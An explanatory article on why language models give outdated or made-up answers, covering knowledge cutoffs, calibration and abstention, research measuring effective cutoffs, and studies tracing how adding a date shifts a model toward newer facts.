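# How outdated training data and uncertainty cause AI failures, and how language models are kept current

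## How a language model falls behind the world

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people consult them about medicines, laws, software and the news. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from a huge body of text that its developer collected before training it. Collection stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. The finished model then stays in use for months or years, while facts such as who holds a ministry or coaches a football club change.

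Some of a language model's wrong answers are outdated, while others were never correct because the model had little information and produced something plausible anyway. A user who sees only the answer usually cannot tell which kind of error it is. The two kinds have different remedies, so it helps to know how a model acquires knowledge and why that knowledge then stays the same.

### From collected text to a finished model

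The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a series of stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. During pretraining, the model processes this text for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and pretraining adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units.

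OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned" to explain how training adjusts a model's weights. Early in training, the model completes the sentence more or less at random. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, and after a great many sentences it favours likely words such as "right", "around" or "back". Since several continuations remain possible and the choice among them is partly random, the same question can produce different answers.

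A model learns facts the same way. If thousands of pages mention a club together with its coach, training adjusts the weights until the coach's name is the likely continuation of "The club's coach is". Nobody enters the fact in a table or labels it with the date it was last true. OpenAI says its models keep only the adjusted weights, not copies of the sentences they train on, though it also removes duplicates from the data to lower the risk of a model repeating its training text. A model's stored knowledge is whatever it can produce from its weights alone, without search or supplied text. Research papers mostly call this parametric knowledge, because "parameter" is another word for weight.

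A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers make it into one through post-training, in which they train it further on chosen examples and reward or penalise its outputs. The rewards are based on human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Anthropic (2026) describes the same sequence for its own model Claude Sonnet 5.5, with pretraining to acquire language capabilities and then post-training to make an effective assistant. Post-training shapes how the model answers, including whether it ever says it doesn't know. By the standard in Anthropic's report, an honest model should do that "instead of guessing".

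### Fixed weights and changing context

A language model's weights stop changing when it is released. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) summarizes the life of current models as "Train → Freeze → Evaluate → Deploy". A user's correction can affect the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't change the weights, so the next user may well get the old answer. Developers update their models in discrete steps, by training, testing and releasing a new version. Major updates are rare, according to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025), partly because further training of a large model can be impractical and partly because new data can damage what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

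Some models are updated much more often. Cursor retrains its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. This training rewards behaviour that users like, such as code edits they keep, rather than knowledge of recent events, so a model could go through many rounds without learning the name of a new prime minister.

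A model with fixed weights can still use new information if someone puts it in the context, which is the text the model reads while it answers. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and any attached documents. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model trained on. The context differs between conversations, even though the model's stored knowledge is the same for everyone using a given version.

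Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages into the context before the model answers, and its most familiar form is a chatbot's web search. A chatbot's "memory" also works through the context. In an example from Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*, a user states a preference on Tuesday, the system saves a note, and on Thursday it inserts the note ahead of the user's first message in a new conversation. Saving the note does not involve the model's weights. This is one reason to distinguish a model from the system around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other components. Two products that run on the same model can differ a good deal in how current their answers are.

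A hidden state is the set of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers while it processes text.

### One club, three coaches

Take an invented model and an invented football club, Northport, which has changed coach twice.

- July 2023: Ruiz leaves Northport and Beck takes over.
- March 2025: the developer stops collecting text. This is the model's knowledge cutoff.
- July 2025: Beck leaves and Falk takes over.
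- September 2025: the developer releases the model.
- June 2026: a user asks the model, without web search, who coaches Northport.

The model's knowledge of this subject was current only in March 2025, before anyone could use it, and was out of date by the day of its release. Such gaps are common. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a training cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026 for that model, and includes Anthropic's promise not to retire it before 9 June 2027. By then its newest training text will be about seventeen months old.

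In June 2026 the right answer is Falk. This example is modelled on a coaching example in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), which sorts wrong answers by comparing them with a dated record of everyone who has held the post. Under this approach, three wrong names can have three different explanations.

If the model answers "Beck", it names the person who was coach at the cutoff. A careful reader of everything published up to March 2025 would have said the same. The answer is outdated, meaning that it was correct but no longer is.

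"Ruiz" is outdated too, but the cutoff does not explain it. Ruiz had left twenty months before data collection stopped, and the training text very probably reported the departure. That text also contained years of older match reports naming Ruiz, and the same weights were trained on all of it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes cases in which a model gives the older fact by default even though the newer one can be recovered from it. A later cutoff therefore might not correct "Ruiz", even if it corrected "Beck".

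Suppose instead that the answer is "Marsh", and that nobody called Marsh has ever coached Northport. This answer is fabricated, meaning that the model made it up and it was never correct. Elbadry and colleagues caution that a name may fail to match the record because the record has a gap or because the matching procedure missed a variant of the name. If Marsh in fact coached Northport for a fortnight in 2019, the answer is outdated rather than fabricated.

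A fourth error can occur even when the prompt contains the right name. The user pastes in a genuine news report that Falk has taken over, and the model replies that the report must be mistaken because Beck is the coach. The model's stored knowledge has overridden the prompt. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, a term that *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) uses for stored knowledge that contradicts new information in the prompt. Some resistance is reasonable, because people also paste in hoaxes. But a change of coach within fifteen months is not unusual, so the stored name is weak evidence against a report with a later date.

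The same wrong name can be a different kind of mistake depending on the cutoff. If the developer had kept collecting text until December 2025, the change from Beck to Falk would have fallen inside the training period, and "Beck" would have been the same kind of mistake as "Ruiz". Diagnosing an outdated answer therefore requires knowing when the model's knowledge of the subject really ends, which is not always the date its developer states.

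Much writing about AI calls all of these wrong names "hallucinations". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for false statements in generated text, which covers both Beck and Marsh. This broad usage is fine for counting errors, but it makes them harder to fix because it groups errors with different causes. The training text included Beck's name for a good reason but did not include Marsh's in that role.

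### Expired facts and missing grounds

An expired fact is a failure of timing. The model learned what the text had to teach, and the world moved on. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) expresses the risk as a conditional probability:

P(the fact is outdated when someone asks | the fact was true at the cutoff)

If a third of the clubs in a league changed coach between a model's cutoff in March 2025 and a question asked in June 2026, the probability that a randomly chosen club changed coach is one third. The probability that a fact has changed rises as the gap between cutoff and question widens, quickly for coaches and hardly at all for the boiling point of water. Whether a given model ever learned the fact is a separate matter. Elbadry and colleagues make the same distinction. They count a fact as changed if the record at the cutoff differs from the record at a fixed later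 date, whatever the model would have answered.

A language model can get a fact wrong even if nothing has changed since its training cutoff, because the training text contained too little about it. If a user asks who coaches a fourth-division club that the text mentions only twice, the model's weights don't strongly favor any one name. A plausible surname is still a likely continuation of "The coach is", so the model may give a wrong name instead of saying "I don't know".

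The two failures can easily occur in the same reply. If asked how Northport's coach explained last Saturday's defeat, the hypothetical model may reply that Beck blamed injuries in defence. The name is out of date, and the explanation has no basis. Replacing "Beck" with "Falk" would make the reply look current, but the explanation would still be made up.

Both problems can occur in a one-word answer. In March 2025, the text gave good grounds for answering "Beck". By June 2026, the same text gives weaker grounds because coaches change jobs. Someone home from fifteen months at sea would say that it was Beck when they left. The model could truthfully have said "Beck, as of early 2025". Answering only "Beck" gives an outdated fact and presents a guess about the present as if it were known.

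### Confidence, calibration and abstention

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. A researcher can estimate it from the probabilities the model gives to the words of the answer, or can ask the model for a percentage, and the two estimates may differ. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

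Abstention means declining to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a spectrum, with a plain "I don't know" at one end and partial forms such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose" further along. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts "I am not sure" as abstaining. It does not count an answer that takes the question exactly as written without an adequate caveat.

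Wen and colleagues distinguish three grounds for abstaining: the question may have no answer, the model's confidence may be too low, or a reply may conflict with human values, for example by being unsafe. The Northport question is harmless and anyone with a newspaper could answer it, so the only remaining ground is low confidence. The common method is to have the model abstain whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold.

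Suppose the invented model is asked the same question about 100 clubs. Its confidence is 90% for each of 60 famous clubs and 30% for each of 40 obscure ones. At the cutoff it is perfectly calibrated, with the right coach for 54 of the famous clubs and 12 of the obscure ones. If it answers every question, it gets 66 right and 34 wrong. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it abstains on the obscure clubs and gets 54 right and 6 wrong. The threshold prevents 28 errors but also loses 12 correct answers, which is worthwhile if a wrong name does real damage, but not in a pub quiz.

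Suppose fifteen months pass and a third of the coaches the model named correctly lose their jobs. The model's weights have not changed, and we can assume its confidence hasn't either. Of its 54 right answers about famous clubs, 36 are still right. The model still answers all 60 questions with 90% confidence, but it is now right 60% of the time. The threshold stops none of the 18 new errors, because the model's confidence in each is above it.

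If the context included today's date, a model could in principle lower its confidence to account for the time that has passed. Lowering it from 90% to 60% would restore the calibration exactly, but the model would still need newer text to learn Falk's name.

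## Where a model's knowledge really ends

To allow for the time since a model learned its facts, people need a starting date. Developers publish one, called the knowledge cutoff, usually as a single month. But a model's knowledge of some subjects can end long before that month, while its knowledge of others continues up to it. Researchers have found gaps of a year or more between stated and measured cutoffs.

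### Stated cutoffs and the wait before release

The table below gives stated cutoffs for some of the models in use in late 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The Claude release dates come from Anthropic. The GPT-6 Astra date is the day Amazon's cloud service began to offer the model, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Gemini date is the month of Google DeepMind's model card, a short public description of the model.

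| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | about 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | about 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | just over 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 | about 6 months |

The wait can be longer. Google lists a cutoff of January 2025 for *gemini-3-pro-preview*, which it last updated ten months later, in November 2025. The gap then grows after release. Anthropic says the knowledge of *Claude Haiku 4.5* is reliable up to February 2025. It released the model in October 2025 and had no newer small model until Haiku 5.5 replaced it a year later, when Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge was about twenty months old.

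Google DeepMind gives an unusual warning with the cutoff date for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Users should expect updated information in some domains, but in others the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as it does for the Gemini 3 family in general. So in September 2026 the model could be six months behind on one subject and twenty months behind on another. The model card doesn't list the subjects. Since Gemini 3.8 Flash builds on earlier Gemini 3 models, a likely explanation is that later training added newer material only on selected topics.

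### Two dates for one model

Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes two kinds of cutoff. The training-data cutoff is the date the training data extends to. The reliable-knowledge cutoff is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training-data cutoff is July 2025 and the reliable-knowledge cutoff is January 2025. An event from April 2025 falls between the two, so the training data may well cover it, but a user can't count on a correct answer about it.

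The date people see depends on where they look. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for ordinary users, gives only July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, five months later than the reliable date in the developers' documentation. Anthropic also revised the reliable date for Claude Sonnet 4 when the model was already on sale. In mid-2025 it described the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable up to March 2025, but its later guide lists March as the training-data cutoff and January as the reliable date. The definition of the reliable date sets no threshold for how extensive the knowledge must be, so an outsider can't reproduce either figure.

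For some newer models, the reliable cutoff and the training-data cutoff coincide. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both. Even so, a single date summarizes many datasets. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about Claude Opus 5, describes datasets with varying cutoffs, with some data gathered as late as July 2026, the month the model went on sale in the European Union. The reliable cutoff for Opus 5 is May 2026. The datasets include web pages, mathematical data, software code and people's preferences between answers. A late batch of programming exercises would extend the training-data cutoff without teaching the model about recent events.

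### Testing a model against old versions of Wikipedia

Outsiders began measuring these dates with *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "effective cutoff". A model's effective cutoff for a particular source or subject is the date up to which testing shows that the model knows it. A model therefore has a separate effective cutoff for each source or subject tested.

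Their measure is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

This is the same as dividing 1 by the average (geometric mean) probability of the tokens. Suppose a four-token sentence about Northport, the invented football club, ends with the coach's name. The model gives the first three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/8. If the last token is "Ruiz", with a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 4. If it is "Beck", with a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is about 2.8. The lower perplexity means that the weights better fit the version that names Beck, which has a known date.

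Cheng and colleagues did this on a large scale. They took about 5,000 of the most edited pages on Wikipedia and downloaded each page as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they dropped the most extreme scores, since a page might briefly have been replaced by a link to another page, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Because every month covers the same pages, differences between months can't come from some months having easier subjects.

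Results on news articles have to be interpreted differently, because newspapers don't rewrite old articles every month. The researchers measured perplexity on up to 500 *New York Times* articles from each month and looked for the point where it started to rise. For the models they tested, it rose in early 2020, when the web data in those models' training sets ended.

The method also found the correct date for Wikipedia in a test where the answer was known. Three older open models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, were trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity dropped sharply at March 2020. Small versions of Pythia gave more ragged curves than large ones, but the lowest point fell in the same month.

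For newer models, the date of the training data differed from the date of the text they predicted best. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, had a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, yet its perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019. A user who relied on the date of that copy would have thought the model's knowledge of Wikipedia was nearly four years more recent than it was.

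### Old pages and near-copies

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for text that closely matched their Wikipedia pages. They dated each match by the page version it most resembled and found two causes.

Much of the text in a new web crawl is old. Recent models train mostly on text from web crawls, often from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in batches. A batch from 2023 often contains versions of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016, because other websites copy an article once and never update it. In the RedPajama data, over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

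The other cause is incomplete deduplication. Developers use software to remove repeated text, but it often misses copies with trivial differences. In one dataset, Cheng and colleagues found that the filter had kept two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that were identical except that the footnote numbers had shifted by one. Old versions have had years to spread across the web as slightly different copies, so training repeats them many times, whereas the pages in an official copy of Wikipedia usually appear once.

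Removing duplicates from training data can make a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pile deliberately included three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp drop at March 2020 was gone and the effective cutoff was earlier. This comparison is the closest thing here to a controlled experiment, and it suggests that the version of a page a model knows best depends on the number of copies in its training data. Developers might therefore keep a model more current by deliberately repeating recent text.

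The web data used to train the models in this study ends in mid-2023 at the latest, and developers may have improved their filters since. But the sources of raw data haven't changed much. Anthropic, for example, lists Common Crawl among the sources for Claude Opus 5.

Perplexity also has limits. It shows which wording a model predicts best, but RedPajama, which fit 2019 text best, could still have answered some questions about 2022. The researchers stretched every model's curve to run from 0 to 1, which hides how deep each dip was. Heavily edited pages are unlikely to be typical of Wikipedia, let alone of other texts, such as tax law. The method also needs the probability a model gives to each token of a supplied text, which companies with closed models often withhold. Even with those probabilities, nobody outside the company can check the result against the training data. In Ai2's *Tracing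 knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marc Marone says the team analysed some closed models too but could not verify the findings as it could for Olmo, whose training data is public.

### Why the last months are thin

Even a completely up-to-date crawl would cover the final months before a cutoff poorly, because people keep writing about an event for years. A new coach's appointment produces a burst of news reports, followed over the following seasons by match reports, interviews, profiles, a Wikipedia page and its many copies, and perhaps a memoir.

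Suppose an event produces 100 pages in its first month and 10 each month after that. An event from two years before the cutoff then has about 330 pages in the training text, and one from the month before the cutoff has 100. If interest fades more slowly, the difference is larger. People may write almost nothing about a less newsworthy event, such as a change to a technical standard, in its first month, but a great deal by two years later, once they have had to apply it. Crawlers also need time to find new pages.

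This would explain why Anthropic puts the reliable date for some models several months before the end of the data. It also means that knowledge should fade before the cutoff instead of stopping on a particular day, and tests in medicine do find a gradual decline. But a developer can offset the effect by giving recent text extra weight, which may be why the two dates for Claude Fable 5.1 are the same.

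### Asking about the news

LLMLagBench, a benchmark by Pęzik and colleagues, uses only a model's answers, so it works on closed models. The team collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from them. People then reviewed the drafts and kept 1,713, or about seven for each week. They chose questions that nobody could have answered before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, and rejected any with a predictable answer, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

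Each model answers every question without extra comment and may write "I don't know". A second language model compares each answer with the correct one and scores it from 0 (no overlap) to 2 (full agreement). It marks refusals separately. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

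The scores, in order of date, then go to an algorithm called PELT, which looks for changepoints, the dates at which the average shifts. More breaks always fit the scores better, so the algorithm charges a penalty for each one and picks the breaks that minimise

misfit within the segments + penalty × number of changepoints

If misfit is the sum of squared distances from each segment's average, the scores 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 have a misfit of 6 as one segment and 0 as two. With a penalty of 4 per break, a break in the middle is justified because it reduces the misfit by more than the penalty. The series 2, 2, 2, 0, 2, 2 gets no break, because one bad score isn't a lasting change. PELT doesn't require the number of changepoints to be set in advance, so it can detect when a model's knowledge ends in stages.

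Pęzik and colleagues compared the changepoints with the date each developer states and the date each model gives when asked. Their results for three models from 2025 differ a good deal. (GPT-OSS-120B is a model whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.)

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Changepoints found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
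| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok 4's results largely matched the cutoff date given by its developer. Its average score was 1.67 out of 2 until November 2024 and then fell in two quick steps, while refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. The results show little sign that its knowledge thinned in the months before the drop. This may be because the questions were based on stories that appeared in ten outlets on average, and so were widely covered from the first day.

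GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.72 on questions about events up to September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff, and 0.19 on questions about later events. It refused 5.9% of the earlier questions and 32.2% of the later ones, so it still answered most questions about events it knew little about.

Claude Sonnet 4's results are the hardest to interpret. In February 2023, its average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 and its refusals rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. In December 2024, its average fell to 0.05 and its refusals rose to 95.1%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a more limited amount of newer text. If so, the model's knowledge began to decline almost two years before its stated cutoff of January 2025.

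The refusal figures don't always show whether a model lacked knowledge or was being cautious. If a refusal scores 0, dividing the average score by the share of questions answered gives the average score of the answers the model gave. For Claude Sonnet 4, this is 1.75 both before and after February 2023, so its answers were as good as before, but there were fewer of them. It may have known less and declined the questions it couldn't answer well, or post-training may have taught it to be cautious about recent events, including some it knew about. Both explanations fit the averages. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives 0.77 before the changepoint and 0.28 after, so its answers got much worse and refusals can't account for the drop.

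Pęzik and colleagues find a changepoint between 19 and 26 February 2023 in at least eleven models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon. Nine companies are unlikely to have all stopped collecting text in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may have drawn on the same web data. Harder questions can't fully explain the drop, since Grok 4 doesn't show it, but the shared date weakens the case for a training phase particular to Claude.

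The later changepoints are similarly uncertain. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may refuse questions about events after its declared cutoff even when its pretraining included later text. Claude Sonnet 4's 95% refusal rate for events after December 2024 could mean that the model had no later knowledge or that it had learned not to use it.

Models can also be marked right on questions about events after their cutoff. One model, a version of Mistral Small with further pretraining, got full marks on 20 of 252 such questions. Some were lucky guesses, such as which of two players won a tennis match, and others were grading errors. The original Mistral Small refused almost all questions about 2025 and got all 15 of its attempts wrong. The algorithm still found the boundary despite these errors, but because of them, a single right answer about a recent event is poor evidence of a later cutoff.

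LLMLagBench also measures only one kind of knowledge. All the questions come from British and American outlets, just over half of them from two British newspapers, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. A model could be up to date on this material but years behind on Polish politics or building regulations. The team plans versions for individual countries, beginning with Poland.

### What models say about their own cutoff

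Asking a model when its knowledge ends is the simplest test, but a poor one. Pęzik and colleagues list 23 models whose developers state a cutoff. The models' answers were earlier than the stated cutoff in 17 cases, in the same month in 6 and later in none. Some were only a month or two early, but Grok 4's was about a year early and GPT-OSS-120B's was almost three years early.

A language model has no record of its own training, so unless post-training or the context supplies its cutoff date, it answers with a likely continuation, as it does for any other question. Text collected before a model exists can't include that model's cutoff, but it has a lot about earlier models. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Several other models, including one that OpenAI didn't make, gave the same month. They may be repeating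 what people wrote about ChatGPT. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made GPT-OSS-120B very cautious about what it claims to know, or that it may just be bad at assessing itself. Thin coverage of the final months before the cutoff could also make a model's guess earlier. A less direct method infers the cutoff from the verb tense a model uses for dated events, but that has more to do with how a model judges today's date.

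Even when a model correctly gives its official cutoff date, that date may be a poor guide to what the model knows. All four of Meta's Llama models in the comparison gave the month that Meta states. Llama 4 Scout gave August 2024, but its score had already dropped in January 2023, and the last changepoint was in March 2024.

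## Why a model gives the old answer when it has also learned the new one

Suppose the invented model names Ruiz as Northport's coach, even though Beck took over well before its cutoff. The model may never have learned about Beck, in which case someone has to supply the name. Or its weights may hold both names, and it gives the older one when the question has no date. In that case, a small change to the question might be enough to get Beck's name.

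*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) examined whether models learn the period in which a fact holds. *Set the Clock* (2024) found that several models tended to give answers from earlier years, even when their training cutoffs were recent. An experiment in *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives more direct evidence that two versions of a fact can coexist in a model. Researchers trained models on invented facts and, partway through training, rewrote every statement of a fact to give a new answer. The models stopped producing the old answer, but when asked to check it, they still confirmed it as correct, as they did the new one. The training text never stated that the old answer no longer held.

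### One question with and without a date

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* calls this situation parametric temporal conflict. A model has such a conflict over a fact if two conditions hold:

- P(old answer | question) > P(new answer | question)
- P(new answer | question with a date) > P(old answer | question with a date)

The date has to fall within the period when the new answer was correct. For Northport, the invented model might give these probabilities:

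| Question | Ruiz | Beck | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the head coach of Northport? | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| As of 2024, who was the head coach of Northport? | 15% | 60% | 25% |

The same weights produce both rows, so the model must have learned something that links Beck to the post. If Beck had only 1% in each row and Ruiz stayed ahead, the problem would more likely be missing knowledge. No date can make the model name Falk, who took over after the cutoff.

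The formal definition requires the new answer to be much more probable than the old one when the question includes a date. The study counts cases where it is more probable by any margin, so its totals can include cases where the two answers are nearly tied.

### How common the conflict is

The researchers took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The changes cover heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The researchers included a change only if the old holder had served at least 180 days, long enough for people to write about them, and the successor followed within 60 days. They tested four open base models (models without post-training) with 1.5 to 8 billion weights.

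The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two names, rather than having it write an answer. Multiplying the token probabilities would have penalized longer names, so they scored each name by its average log-probability per token, the same average that perplexity is based on. They kept only the changes for which the new name scored at least −3 when the question included a date, which corresponds to an average (geometric mean) probability of about 5% per token. For example, a two-token name with probabilities of 50% and 2% has an average of 10% and passes. The filter removes facts that a model clearly hasn't learned, but a name can pass even if the model wouldn't actually write it.

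| Model | Changes that passed the filter | Conflicts among these | Conflicts resolved by a short date | Conflicts resolved by asking for the current fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28% | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 40% | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 65% | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 66% | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

The researchers identified the conflicts with questions of the form "As of 2024, who was…", so that wording resolves all of them by definition. The 61% to 81% in the table comes from testing the same cases with only "In 2024:" before the ordinary question. Most of the benefit of a date therefore remains when the wording changes. A general request for the most up-to-date fact worked much less well, perhaps because it doesn't tell the model which year to answer for. In comparison cases without a conflict, the short date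 left the preferred name unchanged 93% to 98% of the time.

Conflicts account for only a small part of the outdated answers in this study. Across all 8,746 changes, before any filtering, each model ranked the old name above the new one in 53% or 54% of cases. Adding a date moved Llama from the old name to the new one in 7.3% of cases, but the share with the new name ahead rose only from 46.0% to 50.5%, so about 2.8% must have moved from the new name to the old one. For the smallest Qwen, the same calculation gives 2.4% moving to the new name and 1.9% moving to the old one. Some of its "conflicts" may therefore be near ties that almost any rewording could reverse.

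The remedy also looked much weaker when the models wrote freely. With the short date, they wrote the new name in only 1% to 15% of the conflict cases tested. Many outputs didn't name anybody, such as one saying that the head of state of Sri Lanka "is the President". Base models often continue a question this way, so the test is weak evidence of how an assistant would answer. It does show that the 81% figure measures how often the models preferred one supplied name over another, not how often they answered correctly.

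All these figures also depend on knowing the right answer in advance. The researchers had both names and the date of the change, but a user asking about Northport has none of these. Detecting such conflicts automatically is a separate problem.

### Tracing the preference through the layers

Adding a date shows that a model can prefer the new name, but not where in its computation the choice occurs. To find out, the researchers used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. For Northport, it would work like this:

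1. Run the model on "As of 2024, who was the head coach of Northport?" and save the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
2. Run it on "Who is the head coach of Northport?", for which Ruiz is ahead.
3. Repeat the undated run, but at one chosen layer replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Check which name is ahead. If it is now Beck, the answer has flipped.
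5. Do the same for every layer and every conflict.

The flip rate was near zero through roughly the first 60% of the layers and then climbed steeply. At the best layer, it reached 72% in the smaller Qwen, 82% in Mistral and Llama, and 85% in the larger Qwen. The rates stayed near their peak in the last six of 28 layers in both Qwens, the last nine of 32 in Llama, and the last 14 of 32 in Mistral.

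Replacing one hidden state adds no new text and does not change the weights, so the high flip rates support the view that the new name was available all along. They are weaker evidence of where the preference arises. In the final layer, the last token's hidden state almost directly determines the next token, so copying it largely copies the start of the dated answer, and Llama's flip rate peaks in that layer. The layer where the rates begin to climb is better evidence, because in earlier layers the last token's hidden state does not yet carry enough information to change the choice.

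The date also affects earlier layers, but at other words. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights with sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They blocked attention, which lets the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens. In the early and middle layers, the right club became less probable when the tokens of Ronaldo's name could not draw on the year. From the middle layers onward, blocking the last token from drawing on the year had the same effect.

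A year therefore influences the answer by two routes. It changes the hidden state at the person's name, and it also reaches the end of the sentence directly, where the upper layers turn it into a preference for one club. When Niwa and colleagues copied the hidden state at the name from a run with one year into a run with another, the first year's club became more likely and the second year's less likely, while the likelihood of other years' clubs hardly changed. The route through the name accounted for 64% to 75% of the two routes' combined effect for questions about positions held, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.

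This helps explain the near-zero flip rates in the lower layers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* patched only the last token, so it could not detect the date's effect at the name. Its results show that late layers can override the outdated preference, but not that the preference is stored there. Niwa and colleagues studied only facts that a model answered correctly for at least two different years, so their results explain how including a date succeeds better than they explain why an undated question fails.

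Patching is also hard to interpret when two stored facts compete, because the hidden state copied from one run to another may carry the competing fact with it. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) avoids this problem by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data included one contradictory invented biography, and then patching between the copies. This method isn't practical for studying facts about real office-holders in a finished model.

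In another test, *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* averaged the difference between the hidden states of dated and undated questions over many conflicts. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that can be added to the hidden state of any undated question. Adding it put the new name ahead in 29% to 62% of conflicts. Adding random directions of the same size, to check whether any large disturbance would do the same, put the new name ahead in 18% to 31%.

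Adding the direction flipped 62% of conflicts in the larger Qwen, against 18% for random disturbances. The figures were 52% and 26% for the smaller Qwen, 38% and 31% for Llama, and 29% and 24% for Mistral. This is good evidence for a specific "newer fact" direction in the Qwens, but weak evidence for one in the other two models. Random disturbances flipped more than a sixth of the conflicts in every model, which again suggests that many were close calls. The random disturbances were a control only for the added direction, not for the patching.

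### Whether older facts win by being more common

One explanation is that the training text mentions the old answer more often. Ruiz had appeared in years of match reports before Beck arrived, and Cheng and colleagues found that web crawls are full of old copies of Wikipedia pages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact occurs in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, and that this relationship appears early in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that models were also more likely to give a memorised answer instead of a new one in the prompt when the subject was common in the training data.

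But frequency doesn't always determine which answer a model gives. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model with a billion weights learned and forgot between points in its training. The model recalled frequent facts better overall, but it forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times in an interval and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. The order of the training text can also matter. In the experiment with rewritten facts, the models switched to the new answer when all later passes through the data used it, even though every earlier pass had used the old one. A newer fact doesn't have this advantage if the training run mixes text from all years.

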